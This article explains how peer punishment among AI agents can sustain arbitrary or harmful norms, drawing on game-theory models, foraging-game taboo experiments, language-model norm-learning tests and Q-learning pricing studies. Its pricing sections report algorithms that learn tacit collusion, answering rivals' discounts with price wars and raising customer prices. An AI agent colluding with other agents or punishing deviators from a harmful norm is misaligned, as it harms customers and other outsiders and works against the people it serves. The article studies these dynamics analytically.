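# How peer punishment among AI agents can sustain collusion, exclusion and other harmful norms

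## How peer punishment can hold any norm in place

AI agents are software systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. Some set prices for online shops, some write or check computer code, and some negotiate with other agents or divide work among them. When the same agents deal with each other repeatedly, each one's choices affect how well the others do, so each can reward or punish the others. A seller can answer a rival's discount with a deeper one, a reviewing agent can reject another agent's work, and almost any agent can refuse a deal or file a report.

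A *norm* is a pattern of behaviour that members of a group follow and expect of one another. A *peer sanction* is a penalty that one member imposes on another for breaking a norm. Enforcement is *decentralized* when the members impose the sanctions themselves, rather than leaving it to a court, operator or regulator. Research on the subject began with anthropologists, biologists and economists who wanted to know how large groups of human strangers cooperate, and peer punishment was one of their better explanations. But a norm can also benefit the group while harming an *outsider*, which is anyone the norm affects who has no part in enforcing it, such as a customer, another group or the person an agent works for. *Collusion* is joint conduct that benefits the participants and harms outsiders. A *deviation* is any action that breaks the prevailing norm, whether it helps or harms outsiders.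 A seller that leaves a cartel and cuts its price deviates, and so does a code reviewer that stops running the tests its colleagues run.

When only two parties interact, the victim of a cheat can retaliate by cheating back. In a larger group, retaliation can also hurt members who cooperated. If a group contains one cooperator and one cheat, a third member who withholds cooperation hurts both, a problem raised in *Punish or perish?*, Sigmund's 2007 review of the field. Henrich and Boyd (2001), in *Why People Punish Defectors*, say reciprocity alone is unlikely to sustain cooperation in groups of more than around ten unrelated members. A sanction aimed only at the violator avoids hurting those who cooperated.

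Boyd and Richerson (1992), in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, analysed what happens when members can aim sanctions in this way. If everyone else's behaviour is fixed, a member who violates the norm avoids the burden of complying but draws sanctions. When the sanctions outweigh that burden, the member does better to comply. Punishing is also a burden, but by the same reasoning, if the others sanction anyone who lets a violation pass, the member does better to punish. So in a group where nearly everyone complies, punishes violators and punishes those who fail to punish, each member does best by doing the same. Biologists call such a state evolutionarily stable, meaning that a few newcomers who behave differently do worse than the rest and their behaviour does not spread.

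This reasoning does not depend on what the norm is for. It applies to a rule that members keep a shared well clean and to a rule that they wear a hat on Tuesdays, which is why the paper's title includes "or anything else."

### Ten agents and a costly rule

Suppose ten agents share a rule. Following it lowers an agent's score by 6 points a round, net of any benefit the agent gets from its own compliance. Each punisher deducts 1 point from a violator. An agent that breaks the rule therefore saves 6 points and loses 1 for each punisher among the other nine. With six punishers it comes out even, so seven are enough to make the violation a loss.

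Any benefit or harm the rule brings to the group comes to an agent from the other nine agents' compliance, whether or not it complies itself. The table shows one agent's score for a round in which the other nine comply, under a rule that helps the group, one that does nothing and one that hurts everyone.

| Value to one agent of the others' compliance | Score if it complies | Score if it violates, nine punishers | Score if it violates, five punishers |
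|---|---|---|---|
| +20 | 14 | 11 | 15 |
| 0 | −6 | −9 | −5 |
| −20 | −26 | −29 | −25 |

In every row, the agent loses 3 points by violating the rule if there are nine punishers and gains 1 if there are five. Under the harmful rule, all ten agents score −26 a round when they could score 0 without it, yet none of them can do better by breaking it alone. The table doesn't include harm to outsiders, so its entries would be the same even if the rule took 1,000 points a round from customers.

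In Henrich and Boyd's model, too, the advantage of complying does not depend on the norm's benefit to the group, although they wrote the model for norms that help the group. Each of N members can bear a cost C to produce a benefit B, which everyone shares. A fraction p₁ of the members punish those who do not, each sanction takes ρ from its target, and members fail to do what they intend with a small probability e. The advantage of complying over defecting is (1 − e)[Np₁(1 − e)ρ − C]. B cancels because compliers and defectors both receive it. With ten members, a sanction of 1, a cost of 6 and no errors, complying is better when 10p₁ > 6, the same threshold as in the example.

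The ten agents could just as well settle into a state where nobody complies and nobody punishes, because a lone complier would then lose 6 points without any benefit. Which state a group settles into depends largely on how it starts. If a bad norm takes hold early, by accident or because the agents arrived with it, punishment protects it just as it would protect a good one.

### Who pays for the punishing

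So far punishing has been free. Let each sanction cost the punisher half a point, and suppose that agents that mean to comply slip one time in a hundred. In a group of ten punishers, each then spends an average of 0.045 points a round on the slips of the other nine. An agent that complies but never punishes keeps that 0.045 and still benefits from the order that the others maintain. If agents copy whoever scores best they will copy this one, until too few punishers remain to deter anybody. This is the second-order free-rider problem. (The first-order free rider is the one who breaks the rule.)

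Getting a norm started is harder still because, as Sigmund points out, a few punishers among many violators must punish constantly. In the example, a lone punisher among nine violators would lose 4.5 points a round by punishing them, while each violator would lose only 1.

People still pay to punish others. Sigmund recounts experiments by the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter in which players could put money into a common pool, which the experimenters enlarged and divided equally. Players could then pay to fine one another. Without fines, contributions fell from round to round. With fines, they rose to almost everything the players had, even when the experimenters reshuffled the groups after each round so that players who paid for a fine could not expect to benefit from the fined player's later contributions. Average income was usually lower with fines, at least until cooperation was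 established and fines became rare. Theorists had to explain how this willingness to pay for punishment could last.

Axelrod (1986), in *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms*, simulated players with limited rationality, in which strategies that did relatively well became more common. Being able to punish violators did not guarantee a norm when punishing reduced the punisher's own payoff. Axelrod proposed a *metanorm*, a readiness to punish those who fail to enforce the norm, as in honour codes that oblige students to report each other's cheating. A metanorm looks easy to sustain among the ten agents, because an agent saves only half a point by ignoring a violation and loses more than that if a single colleague deducts 1 point for the omission.

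But that colleague also loses half a point by punishing, and so has the same reason to shirk. Another layer of punishment would solve that problem but create the same one a layer up. Henrich and Boyd accept the logic of infinite layers but find it unrealistic, more a mathematical trick than a description of how people behave. Researchers disagree about the evidence for even the lower layers. Sigmund wrote that experiments had failed to show higher-order punishment. Two years later, in *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms*, Willer, Kuwabara and Macy (2009) described the laboratory evidence for metanorms as compelling, citing among others the sociologist Christine Horne's studies of people who sanction others for how they sanction.

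Henrich and Boyd cut the ladder short with a fact about learning. People copy those who succeed, but they also copy whatever most others do, a tendency known as conformist learning. In the model the two forces add up:

change in p = p(1 − p)[(1 − α)βΔ + α(2p − 1)]

Here p is the share of the population with some trait, such as punishing violators, and Δ is the payoff from having the trait minus the payoff from lacking it. The factor β rescales Δ to between −1 and 1. The weight α, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly people follow the majority rather than the payoff. The conformist term, α(2p − 1), helps the trait spread when more than half the population has it and hinders it when less than half does.

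Conformity alone can hardly keep people complying with a norm that lowers their payoff. Without punishment, α would have to exceed one half, and no useful novelty could ever spread in a population that conformist. Punishment is much easier to sustain, because punishers rarely have to act when nearly everyone complies. The α it needs is roughly the error rate times what a punisher loses by imposing a sanction, divided by what the punished agent loses, which comes to 0.005 for the ten agents. Each further layer of punishment is needed only when another mistake coincides with the earlier ones, so in the example punishers lose about a tenth as much at each layer as at the one below. At some layer, then, even a weak tendency to copy the majority outweighs the gain from not punishing. Once punishment is stable at that layer, agents do better by punishing at the layer below, and so on down to complying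 with the norm itself.

The formula implies that the less effort a sanction takes, the less conformity is needed to keep agents imposing it. Software agents may be able to refuse a deal or file a report with a single message, so even weak conformity may be enough to keep them punishing. Conformity also holds an established norm in place whatever the norm's effects. As Sigmund observes of costly punishment, it works against any trait that is still rare, which would include a reform.

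Neither account explains why people enforce rules that they dislike. In 2005 the sociologists Damon Centola, Robb Willer and Michael Macy suggested that people do this to look sincere. True believers have reason to suspect that someone who merely conforms might be doing so for approval. An anxious conformist therefore criticizes deviants in public, as a true believer would, and adds to the pressure that made everyone anxious. In the sociologists' simulation, a very small fraction of true believers could set off a cascade of conformity and enforcement through a population that privately disagreed.

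Willer and colleagues then tested the behavioural assumptions in the laboratory. In one study, participants tasted wine and decided whether to go along with a group verdict they had reason to doubt. Afterwards they judged their fellow tasters' performance, including that of one who had dissented. Another study used an academic text instead of wine and changed several other conditions. In both studies, participants who had conformed under social pressure went on to criticize the lone dissenter in public, although nothing obliged them to. The last study examined how observers see enforcers and found that enforcing a norm made people look like genuine supporters of it.

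For most norms, the motive to enforce fades as compliance rises because there is less left to correct. The wish to look sincere need not fade, so people can keep enforcing an unpopular norm even when nearly everyone already obeys it. How well enforcement signals sincerity is open to argument. In *Faking It Is Hard to Do*, Kim and Zuckerman Sivan dispute this reasoning, which implies that a group will have enforcement as long as it has insecure members with a reason to fake belief in the norm. It is also unclear how much of the reasoning applies to AI agents, which may have no private opinion to hide. Even so, an AI agent's readiness to punish is poor evidence that the agent, or anyone else, benefits from the rule.

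### Competition between groups, and the freedom to leave

A group whose norm wastes its members' effort should lose ground to a competing group with a better one. Henrich and Boyd use this competition to explain why human norms so often favour cooperation. In their account, conformity and punishment can stabilize cooperation in one group, and that group's success then spreads the norm to others. *The evolution of altruistic punishment* (Boyd, Gintis and colleagues, 2003) belongs to the same tradition. But this selection between groups is far from strict. *The Puzzle of Prosociality* (Gintis, 2001) showed that a norm can be stable even when it lowers the payoffs of both the individual and the group.

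*Altruistic punishment and the origin of cooperation* (Fowler 2005) challenges the 1992 result more sharply by letting members opt out. In its model, individuals can contribute to a joint project, take from it without contributing, contribute and punish, or stay away and receive a fixed payoff, as someone might hunt alone instead of joining a hunting party. Free riders ruin the project and people leave it, after which punishers can enter the population of loners and take over. The only stable population consists entirely of punishers, provided that being punished reduces a member's payoff more than contributing would and that the project yields more than staying away. Fowler concluded that where participation is optional, punishment can enforce only norms that leave the participants better off.

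The argument rules out the bottom row of the table, at least for agents that can leave, because nobody stays in a group that scores −26 when the alternative is 0. Whether an AI agent can leave is usually up to the firm that deployed it. But the argument doesn't protect outsiders. Ten sellers that hold their price high all earn more than they would by staying out, so they easily meet Fowler's condition. Competition between groups doesn't protect outsiders either, because it favours whatever raises a group's own returns, including taking from people outside the group. A cartel does not lose out to a rival group of sellers that earns less. If anything, these pressures remove the norms that hurt only the members and leave those that hurt somebody else.

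### Enforced norms and habits

Punishment can sustain a norm, but it is hard to tell by watching a particular group of agents whether it is doing so. An *enforced norm* is one that agents would lose by breaking, because of how their peers would respond. A *habit* is a regular behaviour that persists although nobody would punish a departure from it. When enforcement works well, almost everyone complies and agents rarely have reason to punish, so a log of the group's behaviour would look much like the log of a group that complies from habit.

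Several things besides enforcement can produce such a log. A learning algorithm may have settled on a behaviour early and stopped trying alternatives. Agents may imitate each other, as people do when they follow a crowd because they think it knows something they don't. People may also go along with a practice because each wrongly believes that the others approve of it, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. Willer and colleagues cite research on college drinking in which most students were privately less comfortable with heavy drinking than they believed other students were. Unlike people, AI agents can also be copies of one model, and ten copies with the same instructions and information may make the same choice without taking any notice of each other.

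How to end a norm depends on why agents follow it. Conformity based on a mistaken belief is fragile, as Willer and colleagues stress, and accurate information about what others think can end it quickly. The same information would not change what the ten agents do, because each would still lose 3 points by being the first to stop. If agents act alike because they are identical copies, they need new instructions or a different model, and cutting off their communication would not help. If they follow the norm only out of habit, one agent with a reason to try something else may be enough to end it.

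A *deviation test* can separate these cases. The experimenter forces one agent to break the pattern, then measures how the others respond and whether the violator gains. In the ten-agent group with nine punishers, the violator saves 6 points and loses 9. In a group that complies from habit, it keeps all 6. A negative response from other agents is not enough to show that they enforce the norm. With five punishers, the violator is punished but still ends up a point ahead.

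For any norm among AI agents, we need to find out who gains from it, whom it harms, and whether the other agents would punish a deviation heavily enough to leave the deviator worse off. Observing sanctions doesn't answer any of these questions. Sanctions can be visible in groups as different as foraging agents that have learned a taboo, pricing algorithms in a price war, and players who fine the most generous contributor (known as antisocial punishment).

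## Taboos learned by agents in a foraging game

The ten agents in the example knew the rule and could work out how much they would lose by breaking it. Agents trained by reinforcement learning start out knowing neither. They act at random at first, receive rewards and penalties, and gradually repeat the actions that were rewarded, so they discover a rule only through its consequences.

Researchers at DeepMind and several universities built a game in which agents learn to avoid a perfectly good food because other agents punish them for eating it. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020) first described the game, and *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022) gave a fuller account. The researchers wanted to know why human societies have so many "silly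 rules", such as dress codes, which have no direct effect on anyone's welfare.

### Berries, poison and a punishing beam

Eight agents, drawn from a population of twelve, move around a small two-dimensional world for 1,000 time steps and eat berries of 24 colours. Each berry is worth 4 points, and berries are so plentiful that the agents hardly compete. One colour is poisonous. A hundred steps after an agent eats a poisonous berry, every further berry earns it only 1 point. By then the agent has eaten many other berries, so it has great difficulty learning which one poisoned it. Each agent has its own neural network, which receives only the pixels around the agent and has no built-in concept of rules or punishment.

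Each agent can also fire a beam at a neighbour. A hit costs the shooter 20 points and the target 35. In the versions with a taboo, the game changes the colour of any agent that eats a forbidden berry. Every agent except the marked one can see this mark. Whoever hits a marked agent receives 35 points, for a net gain of 15, and the hit removes the mark. The group still loses 20 points with each correct punishment, and 55 when the target has done nothing wrong.

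Under these payoffs, and ignoring the time it takes to aim, firing raises an agent's expected score if the target is marked with a probability above 20/35, or about 57 percent. A harmless forbidden berry brings 4 points and risks a loss of 35, so eating it lowers the expected score once other agents punish more than about one violation in nine. A lower rate would be enough to deter an agent with permitted berries close by, because it gives up little by skipping the forbidden one.

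The researchers trained five populations with no taboo, 15 with a taboo on the poisonous berry (the "important rule"), and 15 with that taboo plus an identical one on a harmless berry.

| | No taboo | Poison taboo | Poison taboo and silly taboo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent poisoned | Does not fall | Falls | Falls further |
| Forbidden berries eaten late in training | None forbidden | More | Fewer, with twice as many forbidden |
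| Hits on unmarked agents | Fall fastest | Fall, but some populations relapse | Fall and stay low |
| Group's total points after initial learning | Lowest | Higher | Highest for part of training |

### Learning to punish before learning to comply

In the populations with taboos, agents first learned to stop hitting unmarked agents. Those hits had cost both sides points. They then hit marked agents more often as they got better at recognizing and catching violators. After that, they ate fewer forbidden berries, and punishments became rarer. Until other agents punish violations reliably, a learner has little reason to avoid a forbidden berry.

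A silly taboo helps agents learn enforcement faster by giving them more violators to practise on. Catching a marked agent takes the same skill whatever that agent has eaten, so practice on one taboo improves enforcement of both. Compliance doesn't carry over in the same way, because an agent has to learn to avoid each forbidden colour separately.

Köster and colleagues divided training into ten periods and compared the total points of the two kinds of population with taboos. Populations with the silly rule scored significantly higher in the fourth, fifth and sixth periods, and the first two differences (p = 0.0005 and p = 0.003) remained significant after correction for ten comparisons. The advantage in points did not last, although these populations continued to spend less time poisoned. They still had the burden of enforcing a pointless rule.

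Among populations with only the poison taboo, those that punished more in the first fifth of training spent less time poisoned in the second fifth, with a correlation of −0.79. Among populations with the silly taboo, the correlation was weaker and not statistically significant (−0.39, p = 0.15), although all of them punished a lot early on. These correlations can't establish cause and effect, because all the agents in a group react to one another.

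The researchers also tested agents one at a time. They copied each agent at 20 points in its training, switched off learning, and put the copy in an empty room with a single object. Agents trained with the silly rule were quicker to attack a marked player and more inclined to avoid the poisonous berry. They also avoided the harmless forbidden berry, even though nobody was there to punish them. This avoidance is a habit when the agent is alone, but an enforced norm in the group as long as the others punish violations often enough. Because the copies could not learn, the test doesn't show how long the habit would last if punishment stopped.

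In the 2020 preprint, Köster and colleagues tracked wrongful punishment in individual populations. Some with only the poison taboo learned not to fire indiscriminately, then relapsed, while none with the silly taboo did. The researchers note that such relapses are common in reinforcement learning with neural networks, and they leave open whether the extra practice prevented them. When they varied the game, the silly rule tended to help more if there were more agents or if the poison was harder to identify, because there were more colours or it took longer to work. None of these trends was smooth, and the benefit was greatest with eight agents, the standard number.

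### What harmless rules reveal about enforcement

*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) had already given a different reason why silly rules might be useful. Members of a group need to know whether the others still enforce its rules, and they can find out at little risk by watching whether a rule that doesn't matter is enforced.

The paper's example is arrow-making among the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. On nine foraging trips, Awá men carried 402 arrows and used nine. They keep their arrows warm in smoke and use only dark feathers, though this doesn't seem to improve the arrows. The others mock the one man who uses bright feathers and makes his arrows far too long.

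In the formal model, an important rule is one that benefits somebody else when an agent obeys it. The poison taboo in the berry game would be silly by this definition, because the poison harms only the agent that eats it. Each interaction involves two group members, a potential victim and a bystander, and a third party who may break a rule. The third party obeys the rule if the bystander is a punisher and breaks it otherwise. Under an important rule, the victim gains R if the third party obeys and loses R if it does not. Under a silly rule, the victim's payoff is zero either way. Punishers also give up c of their payoff to show that they are punishers.

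Members can leave the group at any time for a payoff of zero. If c is negligible, staying is worthwhile when θ, the share of punishers, exceeds one half. But members don't know θ and must estimate it from the bystanders they have observed. Observing bystanders under important rules is risky, because a victim loses R whenever the bystander is not a punisher. Silly rules let members observe bystanders without that risk.

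Let d be the share of interactions that silly rules govern, and suppose these interactions are added to the important ones rather than replacing them. A member could watch 1/√(1 − d) interactions and then decide whether to stay. On average, (1 − d)/√(1 − d) = √(1 − d) of these would be important. With d = 0.99, the member sees 10 interactions, of which an average of 0.1 are important. With d = 0.9999, it sees 100, of which an average of 0.01 are important. As d approaches 1, the member can estimate θ as accurately as it likes while risking almost nothing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this strategy to prove that if c is zero, the benefit of being told θ outright shrinks to zero as d approaches 1.

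The proof requires c to be zero, and in the simulations the benefit persisted only when c was small. With d = 0.9, one interaction in ten is important, and a punisher may lose c in each of the ten. If c is 0.02, these losses add up to as much as 0.2 per important interaction. That equals the victim's average gain from an important interaction (0.6 − 0.4) when R is 1 and 60 percent of members are punishers. In simulated groups of 100 whose members already had a good idea of θ, setting c to 0.02 made groups with many silly rules collapse quickly, while those with the fewest kept their size.

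The silly rules helped groups when c was small and members were unsure of θ, the share of punishers. About three quarters of the groups with many silly rules (d = 0.9) lasted 250 time steps, with an average of 50 members. Groups with fewer silly rules either collapsed or lost most of their members before stabilizing. When only 40 percent of members were punishers, so that everyone was better off leaving, groups with many silly rules broke up sooner than groups with few.

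### Learning the rule from the sanctions

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) let the agents decide what was taboo, a decision the designers had made in the berry game. All agents have access to a public record of every occasion on which one agent could have punished another, including what the potential punisher saw and whether it punished. Each agent uses this record to train a classifier, a neural network that predicts whether the group would punish the behaviour in view.

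The designers then gave each agent an incentive to punish as the group does. An agent earns a small bonus for firing when its classifier puts the probability of disapproval at one half or more, and receives a penalty, twice the bonus in the main experiments, for firing when the probability is lower. This incentive can turn a chance difference early in training into a norm. If the agents, still acting mostly at random, happen to punish one behaviour slightly more often than another, the classifiers learn the difference and the bonus encourages more punishment of the same kind.

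Vinitsky and colleagues tried this in two games. In the first, 16 agents plant and eat red, green and blue berries. A colour grows faster the more of the field it covers, so the agents do best if they all plant the same colour. Half of them get 2 points for a red berry and 1 for any other, and the other half get 2 for green and 1 for any other. Planting takes time that an agent could use to eat, so each agent is better off leaving it to the others. In the second game, agents clean up two kinds of pollution, and apples grow well only if the agents concentrate on one kind. In both games, an agent's colour shows the work it did last, and grey is a sign of free riding. The beam freezes its target for 25 steps, and the target loses 10 points if it is hit again soon afterwards.

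Over 20 runs of the planting game and 10 of the cleaning game, groups with classifiers coordinated better than groups without them and earned more on average, even after subtracting the losses from punishment. They punished about as often as the other groups in the planting game and more often in the cleaning game, so the improvement must have come from how the agents used the beam. In the planting game, agents were more likely to be hit for free riding, or for planting the second most common colour, than for planting the dominant one. This is evidence that sanctions favoured the norm, but it is not a deviation test because it doesn't show whether an agent that broke the norm would have ended up worse off.

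Some groups settled on blue, which no agent prefers. We can use the game's growth rule to estimate how much they lose. A field of one colour produces three times as many berries as an even mixture of all three. If the agents ate everything that grew, and the mixture yielded one berry per agent in some period, the average agent would earn 1.33 points from the mixture, 3 from an all-blue field and 4.5 from an all-red or all-green one. Once a blue field had been replanted as red, the agents that like red would earn twice as much and the others would earn the same as before. But an agent that starts replanting alone has to do the work itself, slows the growth of the dominant colour and risks punishment.

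Vinitsky and colleagues attribute the blue outcome to chance. If agents happen to plant blue early and punish free riders, the classifiers learn to label planting blue as approved. The blue fields shrank slightly as training went on, perhaps because no agent preferred blue. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) lists such dependence on early history among the dangers of norms that agents enforce informally, along with entrenchment and the exclusion of agents that do not conform.

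The method also needed its designers to stop training the classifiers partway through. When the classifiers in the cleaning game went on learning, earnings rose early and then fell. One possible explanation is that once nobody breaks a norm, the record contains no new examples of punishment, and the classifier may forget what the group used to disapprove of. In an early version of the planting game, agents kept recolouring berries just to avoid looking like free riders, until the designers changed the rule that turned planters grey.

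### Whether a harmful taboo would work as well

An agent in the berry game cannot tell the poison taboo from the silly one unless it has worked out how the poison acts. Under both taboos, violators are marked in the same way and lose 35 points when punished, while the punisher gains 15. Suppose the designers had added a ninth player with no beam and marked any agent that left food for it. The other eight would receive the same kind of signal as before and would presumably learn to punish generosity, because the signal shows what the group punishes but not who benefits from the rule. As with the ten agents, obedience depends on whether an agent loses less by obeying than by being punished (here 35 points a hit), regardless of whether the ninth player goes hungry.

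The model of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also gives no payoff to the third party who obeys or breaks the rules, who is not a member of the group. A rule that made passers-by hand over their money would therefore count as important, because a member gains whenever somebody obeys it. Silly rules that impose little burden would help the members judge whether they could rely on that income.

All of this is inferred from how the systems work, because neither foraging experiment included an outsider. In the berry game, the designers also chose the taboo and rewarded the agents for enforcing it. Köster and colleagues say that they supplied a "hefty reward" and did not show that punishment would evolve. They suggest that such a reward might come from the combination of higher-order punishment and weak conformity that Henrich and Boyd proposed. Vinitsky and colleagues let the content of the norm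 emerge but still rewarded agents for punishing with the group. In their blue fields, learning agents enforced a norm that no designer chose and that left the group worse off than the alternatives, although the members themselves bore the loss. Vinitsky and colleagues accept that in some games their method might select only harmful or deeply unfair norms, but they do not present such a game.

*Internal vs. External* (2026) bears on whether peer punishment appears when designers don't build in a reward for it. Agents deliberated about rules for their group in three environments, with ten runs in each. One was a public goods game in which an agent could pay 1 token to take 3 from another. Across the 30 runs, the agents never proposed a rule that told them to punish each other at their own expense. An overseer or the simulation itself would administer the penalties they did propose. A rule set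 produced by an evolutionary procedure did include costly peer punishment, so designers who select rules by their results might get it without asking for it.

### Language models as newcomers

Language models have read about many human norms, so researchers use arbitrary rules to test whether a model can learn a norm from sanctions. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) conjectures that newcomers will adopt a group's norms after seeing sanctions, including those aimed at others. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *NormGym* by placing a model in a simulated café, shop or similar setting with five to nine scripted agents and one of 50 arbitrary norms, such as a required way of queueing. The model had 200 steps to work out the norm from what the others did and from red crosses that appeared over violators. It then had to complete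 new tasks without violating the norm.

Claude Opus 5, the strongest model tested, managed this in 55.3 percent of trials, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.0 percent. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm, its score rose to 90.7 percent, so most of the difficulty was in discovering the rule. The models' beliefs improved most after their own violations, less after other agents' violations, and hardly at all after they saw others comply. In one trial, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that it had to keep its distance from agents of another group. It kept this belief while other agents broke the supposed rule 173 times without a sanction, and gave it up only after it was sanctioned itself. The simulation issued sanctions automatically and the newcomer could not punish anyone, so these results cover only compliance.

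In Wynn, Satija and colleagues' *Reading the Room* (2026), the agents themselves impose the sanction, as the designers instructed. A newcomer discusses difficult exam questions with two agents that share their answers only if it follows an arbitrary style rule, such as including a certain symbol. Newcomers with only a memory of earlier discussions mostly failed to learn the rule. They did better with an added module that inferred the norm and edited their messages, but they then also copied individual agents' quirks that nobody enforced. The researchers next capped messages at 200 words and introduced wordy quirks, such as opening with a sonnet. Newcomers still copied them, and when the module used the strongest model, both accuracy and compliance with the enforced rule fell by more than half.

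These newcomers treated habits as norms. GPT-5.6 Sol mostly avoided that mistake when Li and colleagues tested it on eight norms it had already mastered. This time, all the background agents also had an unrelated habit that drew no sanctions. The model never identified the habit as the norm, and its success rate stayed at 100 percent on six of the eight norms. The two experiments used different tasks and models. The newcomer in the discussions was a small model, Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, although some of the modules that edited its messages ran on stronger models.

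## Price wars between Q-learning sellers

In the foraging games, the designers rewarded agents for punishing violators, or at least for punishing as their group did. Sellers need no such reward because a price cut already punishes every rival by taking away customers. Economists have asked whether pricing algorithms rewarded only for their own profit might learn to keep prices high and respond to a discount with a price war.

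A simple repeated game shows when a norm of high prices can hold. Suppose two sellers each earn 10 a period while both charge a high price. If one undercuts the other, it earns 18 for one period, after which they compete and each earn 4 in every later period. The seller that undercuts therefore gains 8 now and loses 6 in every later period. If one unit of profit next period is worth δ today (the discount factor), the later losses are worth 6δ/(1 − δ) today. Undercutting does not raise the seller's total profit if these losses are at least 8, which requires δ to be at least 8/14, or about 0.57.

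At a discount factor of 0.95, a two-period price war is enough to deter undercutting, and sellers could then return to the high price. One period would cost the undercutter 5.7, less than the 8 it gained, but two would cost it 11.1.

### A market with two learning sellers

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let two algorithms set prices in a simulated market. Each algorithm sells one product that costs 1 to make, and both choose their prices at the same moment in every period. Demand follows a logit formula, so sales shift smoothly toward the cheaper product rather than jumping to it. Seller 1 sells

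q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two prices and the final 1 represents customers who buy neither product. The competitive price, at which neither seller gains by changing its own price alone, is about 1.47. A monopoly that owned both products would charge about 1.92. The algorithms choose from 15 evenly spaced prices between 1.43 and 1.97.

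They learn by Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning. Each algorithm keeps a table with a row for every pair of prices that the sellers might have charged last period (225 in all) and a column for each of the 15 prices it could charge now. The entry Q(s, a) estimates the discounted profit from charging price a in situation s and pricing as well as possible afterwards. After each period the algorithm updates a single entry:

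new Q(s, a) = (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[π + δ max Q(s′, a′)]

Here π is the profit just earned, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest entry in the row for the new situation s′. The learning rate α, 0.15 in the main experiment, sets how far the entry moves toward the new estimate. The discount factor δ is 0.95.

This table can encode both punishment and deterrence. When a rival cuts its price, the seller moves to a different row, where the highest entry may belong to a lower price. To see how this can deter undercutting, suppose both sellers charge 1.78. By the demand formula, each earns 0.323 a period, worth 6.46 if it continues forever. Undercutting to about 1.60 earns 0.355, but the extra 0.032 is not worth it if the move leads to a row whose highest entry is more than 0.034 lower.

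The algorithms could learn these values only by trying prices that looked bad, so they charged a random price with probability e^(−βt), where t is the number of periods elapsed and β was 0.000004 in the main experiment. This probability fell to two thirds after 100,000 periods and 2 percent after a million. Calvano and colleagues ended a session once neither algorithm had changed its preferred price in any situation for 100,000 periods, and they ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings. The algorithms knew nothing about demand in advance, could not communicate, and were not told to collude.

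The researchers measured the outcome with a profit index, on which 0 is the competitive profit and 1 is what the sellers would earn as a single monopoly. The index was between 0.70 and 0.90 across 10,000 combinations of α and β. In the main experiment it averaged 0.85 with two sellers, 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four. *Tacit Algorithmic Collusion*, a 2026 replication that translated the original code into Python, confirmed the range of 0.70 to 0.90.

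### What happens after a forced discount

Calvano and colleagues tested whether the algorithms' high profits came from collusion, which economists usually define as sellers sustaining high prices through reward and punishment, rather than failing to find something better. They first made punishment impossible or pointless. Algorithms with no memory of past prices cannot punish, and their profits ended up only slightly above what the coarse price grid alone would produce. Punishment becomes pointless in this market when δ is below about 0.40, because even a permanent price war no longer deters undercutting. Lowering δ to 0.35 cut the index to 0.16, and the grid could account for as much as 0.12 of that. The index rose a little as δ fell further, which the researchers attributed to a side effect of δ on the speed of learning.

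They then ran a deviation test. Once prices had settled, they forced one seller to give the discount that would earn it the most in a single period, then let both algorithms price as they had learned to. The table shows a case in which both sellers had settled on a price of 1.78. The profits and the size of the discount come from the demand formula.

| Period | Price of the seller forced to cut | Rival's price | Profit of the seller forced to cut |
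|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 1.78 | 1.78 | 0.32 |
| 1 | About 1.60 | 1.78 | 0.36 |
| 2 | Just above the rival's | About 1.54 | About 0.25 |
| Next few periods | Rising | Rising | Rising |
| After 5 to 7 periods, usually | 1.78 | 1.78 | 0.32 |

In the second period alone, the seller lost about twice what it had gained from the discount. The discount was unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases. Other price cuts were almost always unprofitable too, and on average lowered the present value of the seller's profits by 3 to 4 percent. From a starting price of 1.78, the rival dropped to about 1.54 whatever the size of the cut, so it answered small cuts with larger ones. The seller that had been forced to cut also priced low in the second period, as if it expected the retaliation, although its rival's last price was still high.

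Unlike the sellers in the worked example, none of the algorithms learned to punish forever. Calvano and colleagues explain that with so much random experimentation, one seller would soon have cut its price by accident and started a permanent price war between them.

When both prices rise from 1.47 to 1.78, each buyer pays 21 percent more, and the share of potential customers who buy anything falls from 94 to 83 percent. Under the logit formula, customers lose about 0.27 per potential customer, which is more than the 0.20 the two sellers together gain.

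### Whether the threat keeps prices high

Critics accept that these algorithms reach high prices but doubt that the threat of a price war sustains them. Some point to the update rule, which changes only the estimate for the price the algorithm charged. In 2022 Asker, Fershtman and Pakes studied algorithms that also estimate what every other price would have earned in the same period, and found that prices typically fell to the competitive level. Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov (2024) pointed to how much the algorithms explore by trying different prices. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) describes the algorithms in that line of work as having too little memory for threats, yet still reaching high prices when they could explore only a little. Similarity can also matter, because two identical algorithms that never act at random try the same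 prices at the same time, and neither learns what undercutting would earn.

Calvano and colleagues replied in 2023 by distinguishing genuine from spurious collusion, a distinction that *Learning to Charge More* (2025) summarizes. Collusion is genuine, and therefore an enforced norm, if rewards and punishments sustain the high price. It is spurious if the price stays high only because the algorithms have not learned that undercutting would be more profitable. Calvano and colleagues classed their 2020 sellers as genuine colluders because of how the sellers responded to forced price cuts and because profits depended on the discount factor. They classed collusion as spurious when high prices appear after every entry in the Q-table starts out far too high. In 2020 they had reported almost perfect collusion from such a start, with random exploration switched off.

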